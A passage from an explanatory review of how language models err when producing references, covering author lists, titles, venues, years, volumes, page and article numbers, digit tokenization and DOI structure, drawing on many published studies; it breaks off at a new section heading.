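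This is very close to the 51.7% in the biomedical test. If all those lists had six names and the errors were independent, the models would be getting about 90% of individual names right, not far below their 95.8% for the year. Opus 4.6 would be getting 96% of names right and Sonnet 4.5 81%, so a 15-point gap per name would produce a 50-point gap per list. On this reading, models score badly on author lists mostly because each list contains several names and one wrong name makes the whole list wrong.

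But errors within a list are not independent. If they were, about three quarters of the wrong six-name lists would contain exactly one wrong name. Topaz and colleagues report that the wrong lists typically had the right first author and invented names for all the others. If every wrong list had one right name and five wrong ones, the models would get only about 60% of individual names right, and the whole-list score would still be 51.7%. A whole-list score is therefore a poor guide to how many names are wrong unless the study also reports how the errors are distributed.

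Dependence between errors can also increase the share of author lists a model gets entirely right. If a model averages 90% per name on six-author papers and no two errors fall in the same list, only 40% of the lists will be right. If a list with one wrong name always has all six wrong, 90% will be right. Real models should fall somewhere between, partly because a paper's fame affects every name on it. For example, if a model gets every name right on half the papers and each name on the other half right with probability 0.8, it still averages 90% per name. But it gets 63% of the lists right, compared with 53% if errors were independent and equally likely for every name.

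### Later names and the length of the list

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested author recall on its own. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers in eight disciplines and asked who wrote them. The models could not use search. A name counted as correct if the surname and first initial matched, and a partly correct list earned partial credit.

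Accuracy is lower for authors later in the list. Among answers with at least one correct author, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. It was no more accurate on the last author than the position would suggest, even though in many fields the last author is the senior researcher and often the best known.

One likely reason is that other texts name a paper's first author far more often than the rest. A text that mentions "Topaz et al." strengthens the link between Topaz and the paper but not the link between Zhang and the paper, and many reference styles also shorten long author lists. None of these studies tested this explanation. Models also write from left to right, which probably adds errors because a wrong second name can lead to a wrong third.

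Models also give the wrong number of names. For papers with a single author, they gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them wrong. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave an average of 10.0 names, 7.0 of them wrong. The number of names rose too slowly with the true number of authors. The probability pⁿ does not cover these errors, because it assumes that the model lists exactly n names.

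The prompt in this experiment required a list of names and did not allow the model to decline. A chatbot that can decline would presumably invent fewer authors. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time.

A model that fails to produce an author list may still have stored something about it. Zhong and colleagues also showed GPT-4o four author lists for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with at most two citations, where it could recall almost none of the authors, it scored 79% on a scale where guessing scores zero. The wrong options came from the same broad discipline, so GPT-4o could have picked some of the right lists by linking names to the paper's narrower topic.

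The researchers then made the wrong options harder to rule out. In one version, each wrong list differed from the true list by one name, and GPT-4o did about as well as before. This version may still be easy, because if the swaps fall on different authors, the true list is the only option in which every name also appears in another option, and a model could find it without knowing the paper. In another version, the researchers swapped in a real collaborator of the first author. GPT-4o's score dropped but stayed far above chance, which is better evidence that the model had stored something about who wrote the paper.

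### Strict matching when the model can search

Web search makes invented coauthors much rarer. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to be correct, not just the first author's, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Requiring the right order as well lowered it only to 79.5%, so a model that found the right names almost always put them in the right order.

Requiring every surname turned 310 of the 2,793 entries from correct to incorrect. The researchers sorted them by cause:

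| Cause | Share of the 310 entries | Share of all entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list left out coauthors or stopped early | 33% | 3.7% |
| The names differed only in formatting | 27% | 3.0% |
| Most of the surnames were different | 23% | 2.5% |
| The list contained extra authors | 17% | 1.9% |

About 83% of the entries would have passed the strict rule without the formatting differences. Extra or substituted authors account for only 4.4% of all entries, and a shortened list, the most common cause of failure, misleads readers less than an invented coauthor does.

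Accuracy fell by similar amounts on highly cited papers (from 97.0% to 87.4%) and on papers from 2025 and 2026 (from 79.8% to 68.2%). If the models had been filling in coauthors from memory, the drop would probably have been much larger on the new papers. Incomplete copying from search results fits these numbers better.

Even the strict scores are generous, because for papers with one or two authors the model could copy the complete list from the prompt.

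### Whose names models remember and invent

Models reproduce author lists most accurately for highly cited papers. Zhong and colleagues scored errors by dividing the number of wrong and missing names by the number of different names on the model's list and the real one combined. In their test, this score was above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of a paper's citations, after adjusting for the number of authors, title length, year and discipline.

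In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) found that language models also recall coauthors better for highly cited researchers. They asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list the main coauthors of 1,596 researchers, half of them highly cited for their discipline and region and half little cited. The score was roughly the share of coauthors' surnames in OpenAlex that a model recovered. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. Mixtral scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 0.49 and 0.32.

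The matching rule was loose enough to accept "Yang" for "Wang". With a much stricter rule, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the rule, but highly cited researchers kept their advantage. The study reports no significant gap between the two groups in clinical medicine, but this exception depends on using Google Scholar as the standard. With OpenAlex, the gap was significant for all three models. The task also differs from writing a reference, because the models had to list everyone a person has worked with rather than the people who wrote one paper.

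When a model invents a reference, it tends to credit people who are already prominent. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They looked for titles that matched no known work and compared how many appeared before and after language models came into wide use. This let them estimate how many references models had invented without deciding the origin of each one.

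Zhao and colleagues also tried to match the names in invented references from the preprint server arXiv to real researchers. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match anyone. Those that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people named in comparable real references. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common, a result the researchers call suggestive. The invented references also listed fewer authors.

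Some of the advantage for prolific researchers could come from how the audit matched names to researchers. An invented name counted only if it belonged to a researcher whose work was close to the topic of the citing paper, and someone with hundreds of papers has more chances to match. The audit also covers only references with nonexistent titles, so it does not show who gets the credit when a model puts the wrong coauthors on a real paper.

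The evidence on ethnicity is more mixed. Zhong and colleagues used surnames to sort the invented authors into broad groups and found proportions close to those among real authors. Chinese names, for instance, made up 17.3% of the invented names and 16.2% of the real ones. When they counted each distinct invented name once, English, Korean and Japanese names were overrepresented by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8, and Russian and French names were underrepresented. Surnames are a crude guide to ethnicity, so these figures only support comparisons between large groups.

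### Errors in human reference lists

People get author lists wrong too, but they mostly leave names out. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 225 author errors, most of them omissions. One computing education paper cited a brain-imaging study of programmers by Krueger, Huang, Liu, Santander, Weimer and Leach, but its reference left out Huang and Liu.

The 225 errors come from 39,620 references that the researchers had matched to records in a publisher's database, a rate of about 0.6%. The true rate is probably higher, because their program flagged only lists that had little overlap with the record, so a list missing one author out of six could easily have passed. The papers date from 2021 to 2026, so language models may have written some of the references.

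The same study found 17 references that combined a real title with false details, which it attributed to language models. All 17 had invented or misattributed authors, and only seven included a correct author. One reference gave the correct title, venue and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credited it to three prominent computing education researchers who had not written it.

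Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021, before the arrival of chatbots, and in 2025, after it. Misspelled names, missing authors and extra authors were frequent in both years. No author list from 2021 had more than half its authors wrong, but 46 lists from 2025 did, spread over 15 papers.

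Bienz and colleagues could not prove that language models wrote these references, and the 46 include references to nonexistent works, for which every author counts as wrong. A missing coauthor is weak evidence that a model wrote a reference, since people and models with search both leave names out. A real title with mostly wrong authors is much stronger evidence, because careless copying does not normally replace most of a paper's authors.

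## Titles and venues

In most tests, models get titles right far more often than author lists. Part of this difference comes from how the tests work, because researchers usually search for the cited work by its title. If the title is badly wrong, they often classify the whole reference as fabricated and exclude it from the field scores, whereas a badly wrong journal stays in the scores as an error.

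### How title matching favors titles

Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models and counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper, whatever the other fields contained. Their table of accuracy by field has no row for titles because it includes only references whose titles matched a paper. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team used a similar rule in an earlier audit of published biomedical papers, counting a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing and only as an error if it existed but had the wrong identifier.

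An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a researcher describes ten specific papers to a model and asks for the full reference to each. The model gets three titles and three journals wrong:

| References | Title | Journal | Does the title lead to a work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 5 to 7 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8 to 10 | Unrecognizable | Right | No |

If the researcher scores all ten references, titles and journals are each right 70% of the time. If the researcher keeps only the seven whose titles lead to a work, title accuracy rises to 100% and journal accuracy falls to 57% (four out of seven), because all three wrong journals are in references with correct titles. If the wrong journals were instead in references 8 to 10, which have the wrong titles, both fields would score 100% after the filter.

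The researcher can score all ten only because the request specified the papers. When the request is open-ended and a study counts fabricated references, it has to mark their journals wrong as well as their titles. Title errors then lower the journal score, but not the reverse.

Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, had GPT-4 write a review article on preserving fertility in men and boys, with 25 references. Nine references were entirely correct, 12 had a real title but an error elsewhere, and four had titles that matched no existing work. The title was right in 84% of all the references and in 100% of the 21 real ones. The 100% doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because a reference counted as real only if its title was real.

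Researchers also have to decide how much a title can differ and still match. Topaz and colleagues used a similarity score based on shared runs of characters, and checked every candidate that scored 0.90 or more by hand. Changing "generated" to "produced" in the title of Walters and Wilder's article gives a score of about 0.93, so the reference would still count as real. Changing "errors" to "mistakes" as well lowers the score to about 0.86, so the reference would count as fabricated even with the right authors, journal and DOI.

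### What wrong titles look like

The mildest errors are differences in formatting. Rao and Callison-Burch ignored capitalization and typesetting commands when they compared titles, but 13.9% of titles still matched only partially, which is more than two thirds of all the titles that failed. They attribute most of these partial matches to formatting, but they told the model judging the titles to give formatting slips, small changes of wording and missing subtitles the same label, so the 13.9% can't be broken down by type of error. Readers could find the paper from almost any of these titles. Counting partial matches as correct would raise title accuracy from 80.6% to 94.5%, about what Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5.

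The wording of other titles is clearly wrong. For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied errors in real manuscripts, then built a set of false references to test citation-checking software. Some of the false titles replace a technical term with a related one, and others paraphrase the whole title. In the running example, "bibliographic citations" might become "scholarly references", or the whole title might become "How ChatGPT invents and distorts its sources". Because the researchers made these errors deliberately, the set can't show how often models make them.

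ChatGPT-5 got 840 of 2,736 titles wrong in the orthopaedic test by Bernstein and colleagues. At most 195 of those errors were in fabricated references, so at least a quarter of the other titles were wrong. ChatGPT shortened titles and sometimes merged similar ones, and it seemed to do better on distinctive titles. Trials of the same operation can have nearly identical titles, which makes them easy to mix up. The study counted a typo the same as a title made from two papers, so we can't tell how many of the 840 errors would have stopped a reader from finding the paper.

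It is hard to tell a distorted title from an invented one automatically. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) scored 69,557 references from ten models, each against its closest match in three databases. The title was worth 60 points, the authors 20 and the year 20, and a reference needed 80 points to count as real. A reference with the exact title but the wrong authors and year would therefore score 60 and count as hallucinated.

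Of the references that fell short, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and Naser calls these probably real. A check of 75 of them, using a model with web search, confirmed 71. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64. Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles and concludes that models distort references more often than they invent them.

That conclusion is less secure for the 50-to-64 group, because databases with millions of papers will often contain something that shares half its words with an invented title. In Naser's check of 75 references that scored below 65, the model with web search classified only eight as real. Zhao and colleagues had a similar middle category in their test of four models and checked 35 references from it by hand. They found 16 fabricated and four real, and could not settle the other 15.

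Sometimes the title is real but belongs to a different paper from the one requested. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for a paper called "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy", about an operation to remove a kidney and its ureter. GPT-5 returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", a real paper by the same first author from the same year. The journal, volume and pages were correct for that paper. The answer was wrong only because the request named another paper, and a checker would probably have marked the same reference correct after an open-ended request for papers on this operation.

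In other cases the title and the identifier belong to different papers. Topaz and colleagues found a reference that combined the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. They relied on the title and classed such references as partial matches.

A model can write a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. One of the four references GPT-4 invented in Safrai and Orwig's test was "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys: the role of the testis and potential alternatives". GPT-4 credited the paper to three researchers who work in the field, and the DOI led to a different article on fertility preservation. Safrai and Orwig, who are specialists themselves, thought the reference could mislead an expert.

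*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example of an invented title, cited in a paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The reference credits "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" to "Nanda, N.", probably Neel Nanda, who published related work that year. Ansari put only one of 100 fabricated references in this category, but put another 66 in a separate category for total fabrications, which presumably have invented titles too.

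Models don't seem to copy these titles from fabricated references already in print. When models supplied titles for passages from which Topaz and colleagues had removed a known fabrication, their titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the removed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why venues are easier to guess

A model that hasn't memorized where a paper appeared can still infer likely journals from its subject. A trial of a hip operation probably appeared in an orthopaedic or general medical journal, and only a few of these are well known. Page numbers can't be narrowed down this way. A journal's name also appears in far more references than any one paper's title, so models have many chances to learn it exactly. This may be why Walters and Wilder found so few invented journals, even in invented references.

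Checkers are often lenient about venue names as well. Rao and Callison-Burch compiled 141 accepted names for their 40 venues, so that an abbreviation would match the full name. This list could not settle the venue in only 99 of the 2,793 entries, of which 94 were wrong and five were variant spellings. Most of the other venue errors were omissions, so when a model with search named a venue, it was usually right.

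The wrong venues were mostly close to the right ones. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common patterns, without saying how many of the 94 fit each:

| Pattern | Venue the model gave | Venue on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint server instead of conference | arXiv | ICML, a machine learning conference |
| Sibling journal from the same publisher | *JCO Oncology Practice* | *Journal of Clinical Oncology* |
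| Neighboring journal in the same subfield | *Physical Review A* | *Physical Review Letters* |

The patterns overlap because the American Physical Society publishes both physics journals. Shi and colleagues created their false venues in much the same way, by replacing a journal or conference with a related one.

Rao and Callison-Burch count all 94 as errors, but that is probably too harsh for the preprints, because a model that named arXiv may have correctly described one of the many AI preprints missing from their records. But *JCO Oncology Practice* is the wrong journal for a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. The names are so similar that a reader might not notice the mistake, and someone looking through the wrong journal's issues would not find the paper.

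### Guessing a journal or remembering it

In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, without web search, the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess the journal, the year, the first author's affiliation and the number of citations. The articles were about 1,000 of the year's most cited papers, about 1,000 papers with no citations, and the output of eight large journals. He also gave the most cited papers and the uncited ones to GPT-4.1 and five open models.

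GPT-4o-mini named the right journal for 32.6% of the year's most cited papers and 2.7% of the uncited ones. GPT-4.1 was the best of the seven models, at 56.8% and 6.4%. The open models scored between 23.8% and 39.6% on the most cited papers, and none reached 3% on the uncited ones.

Thelwall suggests that models identify the journals of highly cited papers more accurately because every reference to a paper repeats its journal. That is probably part of the explanation, but guessing could produce a similar gap. Highly cited papers often appear in famous journals, and *Nature* was GPT-4o-mini's most common guess for that set. A model that answered "*Nature*" because the abstract described an important result would sometimes be right without having memorized the paper.

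The single-journal sets help separate the two explanations, because within one journal a preference for famous journal names can't favor the more cited papers. If memory explained most of the correct answers, accuracy should rise with citations inside each journal. Thelwall found no reliable rise, and in *Chemical Engineering Journal* the model did worse on the more cited articles. One of these, on using the blood pressure drug losartan to protect steel from corrosion, had 448 citations, but GPT-4o-mini placed it in *Journal of Hazardous Materials*.

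Its most common guesses also look like inferences from the topic:

| Actual journal | Articles | Journal named correctly | Most common guess | Times guessed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Physical Review B* | 5,048 | 41.7% | *Physical Review Letters* | 2,505 |
| *Nature Communications* | 6,778 | 18.4% | *Nature Communications* | 1,247 |
| *Chemical Engineering Journal* | 4,456 | 6.2% | *Advanced Materials* | 439 |
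| *Frontiers in Psychology* | 5,408 | 4.0% | *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* | 246 |
| *PLOS ONE* | 15,034 | 3.5% | *BMC Public Health* | 765 |
| *IEEE Access* | 11,593 | 2.9% | *IEEE Transactions on Wireless Communications* | 533 |
| *ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces* | 5,832 | 2.5% | *Advanced Materials* | 1,492 |
| *Energies* | 7,976 | 0.3% | *Renewable Energy* | 459 |

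For papers in *Physical Review B*, about 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers named one of two journals, and it chose the wrong one more often than the right one. Its score of 41.7% is by far the highest for a single journal, but it is weak evidence that the model remembered the individual papers, because the topic had already narrowed the choice almost completely. Topic helps much less with *PLOS ONE*, which publishes in every field, because a paper's subject tends to suggest a specialist journal instead.

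Topaz and colleagues found 97.1% journal accuracy in the references they called verifiable, which guesses this poor can't explain. Those references already had a correct title and a working identifier, and a model that can reproduce both for a paper has usually learned its journal too. Thelwall, by contrast, chose the papers himself, including many that the models would never have cited on their own. The two tests also used different models, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

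The wording of the request also affects whether a model gives an answer. When Thelwall asked ChatGPT in a pilot to report the facts about each article, it often left fields blank, so he changed "report" to "guess". In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o was asked about the publication status of finance and accounting papers and could answer that it did not know. It mostly gave that answer, and it almost never named the right journal. A request for a complete reference is closer to Thelwall's "guess" prompt, because it calls for a journal whether or not the model can recall one.

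## Years, volumes, issues and page numbers

Once a model has named a journal, the year and often the volume are much easier to guess than the issue and page numbers. A year has few plausible values, and in many journals the volume follows from the year. Issue and page numbers depend on when the editors scheduled a paper and how long the papers before it were, which a model usually can't work out from the rest of the reference.

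Recent tests of recall from memory mostly leave out volume, issue and page numbers. Chen and colleagues gave their models a template with no slot for them, and Topaz and colleagues asked only for the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. For models without search, most of the evidence on volumes and pages still comes from tests of ChatGPT in 2023.

### What a model can work out

The topic of the running example almost determines its year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a published study of its references is unlikely to be older than 2023. For a model whose training data ends in 2024, that leaves about two plausible years. The topic helps far less with a paper on the original purpose of Stonehenge, another subject in Walters and Wilder's test, because scholars have written about that for centuries.

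The volume number of *Scientific Reports* is the year minus 2010. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (Kriváchy, 2025) dates volume 3 of *Nature Communications* to 2012 and volume 16 to 2025, so that journal's volume number is the year minus 2009. A model can learn these pairs of year and volume without doing the arithmetic, because they appear many times in its training text.

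The rule of adding one volume per year fails for *The Lancet*, which publishes two. Topaz and colleagues cite their earlier audit of published papers as *The Lancet* 2026;407(10541):1779–81, but an article from 2026 could also be in volume 408. A model that started from volume 401 in 2023 and added one per year would write 404, a volume from 2024. *Nature* is harder still because it published 12 volumes in 2024.

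| Field | Running example, *Scientific Reports* | Audit in *The Lancet* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2023; the topic rules out much earlier years | 2026; the topic rules out much earlier years |
| Volume | 13; follows from the year | 407; the year leaves two candidates |
| Issue | 1; the same for every article | 10541; the volume leaves about 26 candidates |
| Pages or article number | 14045; tens of thousands of candidates | 1779–81; thousands of candidates for the first page, few for the last |

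It is easier to infer the year from the volume or issue number than the other way round. Volume 407 of *The Lancet* can only be from 2026, and because the journal numbers its issues continuously, issue 10541 identifies both the volume and the year. But the reference format puts the issue number last, so a model has to choose the year and volume first. Knowing the issue would also help with the pages, because page numbers continue from one issue to the next and each issue covers only a short range.

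If models always derived the volume from the year, they would get about as many volumes right as years. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test with web search, this was roughly true of two of the three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.1% of years and 82.4% of volumes right, and Gemini 3 Flash got 94.4% and 92.6%. GPT-5 got 87.4% of years right but only 74.8% of volumes. That gap is weak evidence against the rule, because omitted volumes count as errors and the sample includes journals such as *The Lancet*, which publishes more than one volume a year. Separating journals by how many volumes they publish a year would be a better test, but the results do not do this.

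### Years that are off by one

Journals often post an article online months before they put it in an issue. If the article goes online in December and the issue comes out in January, either year is defensible.

Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared the records of 5.9 million articles and reviews, mostly from 2021 to 2023, in Web of Science and OpenAlex. The two databases gave different publication years for 8.1% of them. In 81.7% of those cases, the publication year in Web of Science was exactly one year later than in OpenAlex.

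The researchers then looked up a sample of the disagreements on the journals' websites. Most one-year differences were between the year an article went online and the year of its issue. Only four Web of Science years in the sample seemed to be wrong. OpenAlex tended to use the online year and Web of Science the issue year, but neither did so consistently.

Reference lists normally give the issue year, but models also train on journal web pages and database records, many of which give the online year. A model could therefore learn both years for one paper, and a checker could mark a year wrong even though another database lists it. This matters most when the error rate is low. Topaz and colleagues marked the year wrong in 4.2% of their verifiable references, and differences in version dates could in principle explain all of these errors. Such differences are unlikely to explain most of the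 22% of years that GPT-3.5 got wrong in Walters and Wilder's test.

Neither Walters and Wilder nor Rao and Callison-Burch report how many of the wrong years were off by exactly one. Rao and Callison-Burch did instruct the model that judged unclear cases to label a year "partially correct" if it was off by one because of publication lag, but such a year still does not count as correct in their accuracy score.

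Version dates can also cause much larger errors. ChatGPT often gave the online date for older works. If it did so for a 1975 article that a publisher digitized in 2005, the year would be 30 years too late.

Some years are off by one even when no earlier version of the work can explain the error. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system that checks draft papers, gives an example from Agents4Science, a conference for research done mainly by AI. A paper on protein design cited OpenAI's "Introducing GPT-4.5" with the year 2024, but OpenAI announced and released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025.

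### The right year with the wrong day

Some references, such as those to news articles and web pages, need a full date. When GPT-4.1 mini reconstructed the 50 publication records in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the prompt already contained the authors, title and year, so the model had to supply only the month and day. It gave the right year for 48 of the records, but this is almost no evidence of recall because the year was in the prompt.

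The model usually gave 1 January as the date. Of the 15 dates that the study's main score counts as correct, only five matched exactly. The matching rule accepts 1 January for a paper dated 1 March, because the year and the day agree. Some of the five exact matches may be luck, because databases often store 1 January when only the year is known.

In another part of the study, the model received the names of philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 and had to supply their dates of birth, including the year, or leave them blank. It gave 1,085 dates, of which only about 18% were exactly right. For the German philosopher Kuno Fischer, it gave 22 April 1824 instead of 23 July 1824. The model recalled the right year in this case, but the study does not report how often it did so.

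A year is easier to remember or guess than a full date because every reference to a work includes the year, while few include the month and day.

### Missing issues and invented pages

The models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test seldom gave a wrong issue number, but they often left it out. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because the models got the issue number right almost as often for little-cited papers (71.5%) as for highly cited ones (74.1%). The gap was larger for page numbers, at 74.9% against 93.2%, and accuracy fell much further for recent papers.

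The missing issue numbers probably reflect a habit learned from human-written references, which often omit them. If the model left them out because it had not learned them, it should leave out far fewer for papers with thousands of citations. In their own reference list, Topaz and colleagues give the issue for the article in *The Lancet* but not for one in *Nature*, which appears as "2024;630:625–30". Walters and Wilder did not count a missing issue number as a formatting error, because editions of the APA manual have differed on whether to include it. If habit is the cause, asking for the issue number explicitly should help, but this test did not include such a request.

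Models fabricated page numbers more often than any other field, at a rate of 4.5%. The other page errors were ranges that were missing, partially correct or copied from another paper. The 4.5% probably includes some real page numbers that belong to the wrong paper. When GPT-5 returned the wrong paper on kidney surgery, the judging model labeled the title, journal and DOI as belonging to another work, but labeled volume 23, issue 5 and pages 378–384 as fabricated, although they fit that same work.

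A bare number is usually harder to trace to the paper it came from than a title is. The judge never traced an issue number or a year to another paper in any of the experiments. A human who rechecked 65 of its decisions about page numbers agreed with 81.5% of them.

In 2023, ChatGPT often got the volume, issue or pages wrong but rarely omitted page numbers. In Walters and Wilder's test, only 1% of the article and chapter citations from GPT-3.5 and 2% of those from GPT-4 lacked page numbers. The later models may be more likely to leave a field empty, but they also had web search and a different output format, so it is unclear from the comparison which change caused the difference.

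When asked for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks", a 2012 conference paper, Gemini 3 Flash got the title, authors, year and venue right but gave pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges cover nine pages. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had learned the paper's length but not its position in the proceedings.

There are simpler explanations. Nine pages, including references, was the maximum length for papers at that conference, so a model could produce a nine-page range without having memorized anything about this paper. The range 539–547 would also fit a nine-page paper immediately before this one, or the wrong pages may have come from someone else's reference list.

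A model could also get the first page right and the last page wrong, which would do less harm because readers could still find the article. Rao and Callison-Burch count overlapping page ranges as partially correct but do not report this error separately, so its frequency is unknown.

### Article numbers that become pages

Many online journals have replaced page numbers with article numbers, but much of the software that handles references is still designed for page numbers. Kriváchy traced what happens to articles in online-only journals from Springer Nature, the publisher of *Scientific Reports*.

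The publisher's website offers citations in RIS, a file format that reference managers can import. RIS has no field for an article number, so the website puts the number in the first-page field, leaves the last page blank and gives every article the issue number 1. The running example becomes volume 13, issue 1, first page 14045. This is why some references to the article add an issue number or treat 14045 as a page.

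The publisher's data service gives programs a worse version of the same record. Most of the available formats omit the article number. The first page is always 1, and the last page is the number of pages in the PDF, so a program that used this record would cite a ten-page article as pages 1–10 of its volume.

Such records have probably distorted citation counts on a large scale. In both *Scientific Reports* and *Nature Communications*, five of the ten most cited articles are the first article of a volume. Kriváchy attributes this to databases wrongly crediting article 1 with citations of other articles. He also found references on the publisher's website that gave an article's length instead of its number.

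He did not study language models, but models learn from text like this. A model that gives "13, 1–10" for a *Scientific Reports* article may be reproducing an error common in references made by people and software. A test's answer key can contain the same error. Rao and Callison-Burch's 40 venues include *Nature Communications* and two other online-only Springer Nature journals, and their program compared page fields as ranges. Some of the page errors they counted may therefore be disagreements about how to record an article number, but their results do not show how many.

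### How models split digits

Language models split long numbers into pieces, and the pieces depend on the model. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3 split the date 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06. Neither 102 nor 716 is a month, a day or a year. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into single digits.

If a model splits the article number 14045 in the first way, it writes 140 and then 45. With single digits, it writes five tokens:

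P(14045) = P(140) × P(45 | 140)

P(14045) = P(1) × P(4 | 1) × P(0 | 14) × P(4 | 140) × P(5 | 1404)

These probabilities all depend on the prompt and the text before the number as well. The two products can be equal, so splitting a number does not in itself prevent a model from storing it. Splitting could still affect how easily the model learns the number and what kinds of mistakes it makes. A model that gets 140 right and the second piece wrong will be off by less than 100. A year such as 2023 is split into 202 and 3, so all years in that decade start with the same token and differ only in the last digit.

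Bhatia and colleagues measured how badly each model's tokenizer broke up dates and compared this with the model's accuracy on questions about dates. Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy tended to be lower when dates were more badly split. The correlation was −0.61, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

The correlation does not show that splitting dates causes the errors. The models differed in size and training, and dates from 1700 are rarer in training text than dates from 2015, which would make them harder however the model split them. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters broke up dates less than Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, but it averaged 50.3% on the tasks against Qwen's 57.1%, the opposite of what we would expect if splitting caused the errors.

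*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the link between date splitting and accuracy depends heavily on the language. On date arithmetic, the correlation was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic but only −0.17 in English. The study suggests that models see enough split dates in widely used languages to learn to reassemble them. Most of the references in the tests described here are in English, so this result gives little reason to blame tokenization for wrong years.

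The evidence from dates applies less to page numbers. Both studies put the dates in the prompt and asked the model to reason about them, whereas a model writing a reference from memory has to produce the number. A model may also have seen the year 2023 millions of times and a given article number only a handful of times. No known experiment has compared the page numbers recalled by two models that differ only in how they split digits, so the effect of tokenization on references remains untested.

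## DOIs and PubMed numbers

One wrong digit in a DOI can lead to a different article or to nothing, whereas a reader given a wrong page number still has the right journal. A model can infer more of a DOI from the rest of the reference for some publishers than for others, but it can infer very little of a PubMed number (PMID).

### How publishers build DOIs

The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a chapter of the official DOI handbook, sets out the syntax. Every DOI has a prefix, a slash and a suffix. The prefix is "10." followed by a code for the organization that registered the DOI. That organization chooses the suffix, which can be any length. In the running example, the prefix is 10.1038 and the suffix is s41598-023-41032-5.

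A publisher can use one prefix for thousands of articles, so the prefix is the easiest part of a DOI to learn. Crossref explains that when a journal moves to a new publisher, its existing articles keep their DOIs, including the previous publisher's prefix, so the prefix may not match the current publisher.

The handbook contains the same warning as mEDRA's about inferring anything from a DOI, but one of its own examples has a year in it. In practice, some suffixes describe exactly where an article appeared, and others are bare serial numbers:

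| DOI | What the suffix contains | What the rest of the reference leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7774/cevr.2016.5.1.19 | Journal initials, year, volume, issue, first page | Nothing |
| 10.3390/publications13040049 | Journal name, volume, issue, article number | Nothing |
| 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354 | Journal code, year, a further number | The last four digits |
| 10.48550/arXiv.2202.01037 | The arXiv number, made up of year, month and a serial number | The month and serial number, unless the reference includes the arXiv number |
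| 10.1000/123456 | A serial number | The whole suffix |

The vaccine research DOI at the top comes from Crossref's *Display guidelines* and belongs to an article on pages 19 to 25 of volume 5, issue 1. A model that gets those numbers right and has learned the journal's pattern can write the DOI even if it never appeared in its training data. If the model gets the first page wrong, it will probably get the DOI wrong too. The serial number at the bottom is the handbook's own example.

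*Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (Kim, Kipchumba and Min, 2025) is article 49 in volume 13, issue 4 of the journal *Publications*, and its DOI contains "publications13040049". Crossref recommends another DOI from the same publisher, MDPI, as an example of a suffix with no obvious information in it. That DOI, 10.3390/s18020479, can be read the same way, as volume 18, issue 2, article 479 of the journal *Sensors*.

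Even when a DOI ends in just a serial number, that number may appear elsewhere in the reference. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) has the DOI 10.2196/52935 and the article number e52935 in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. A model that has learned one of these numbers can derive the other. In *Scientific Reports*, the DOI and article number are unrelated, so a model has to learn both.

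### Right pattern, wrong number

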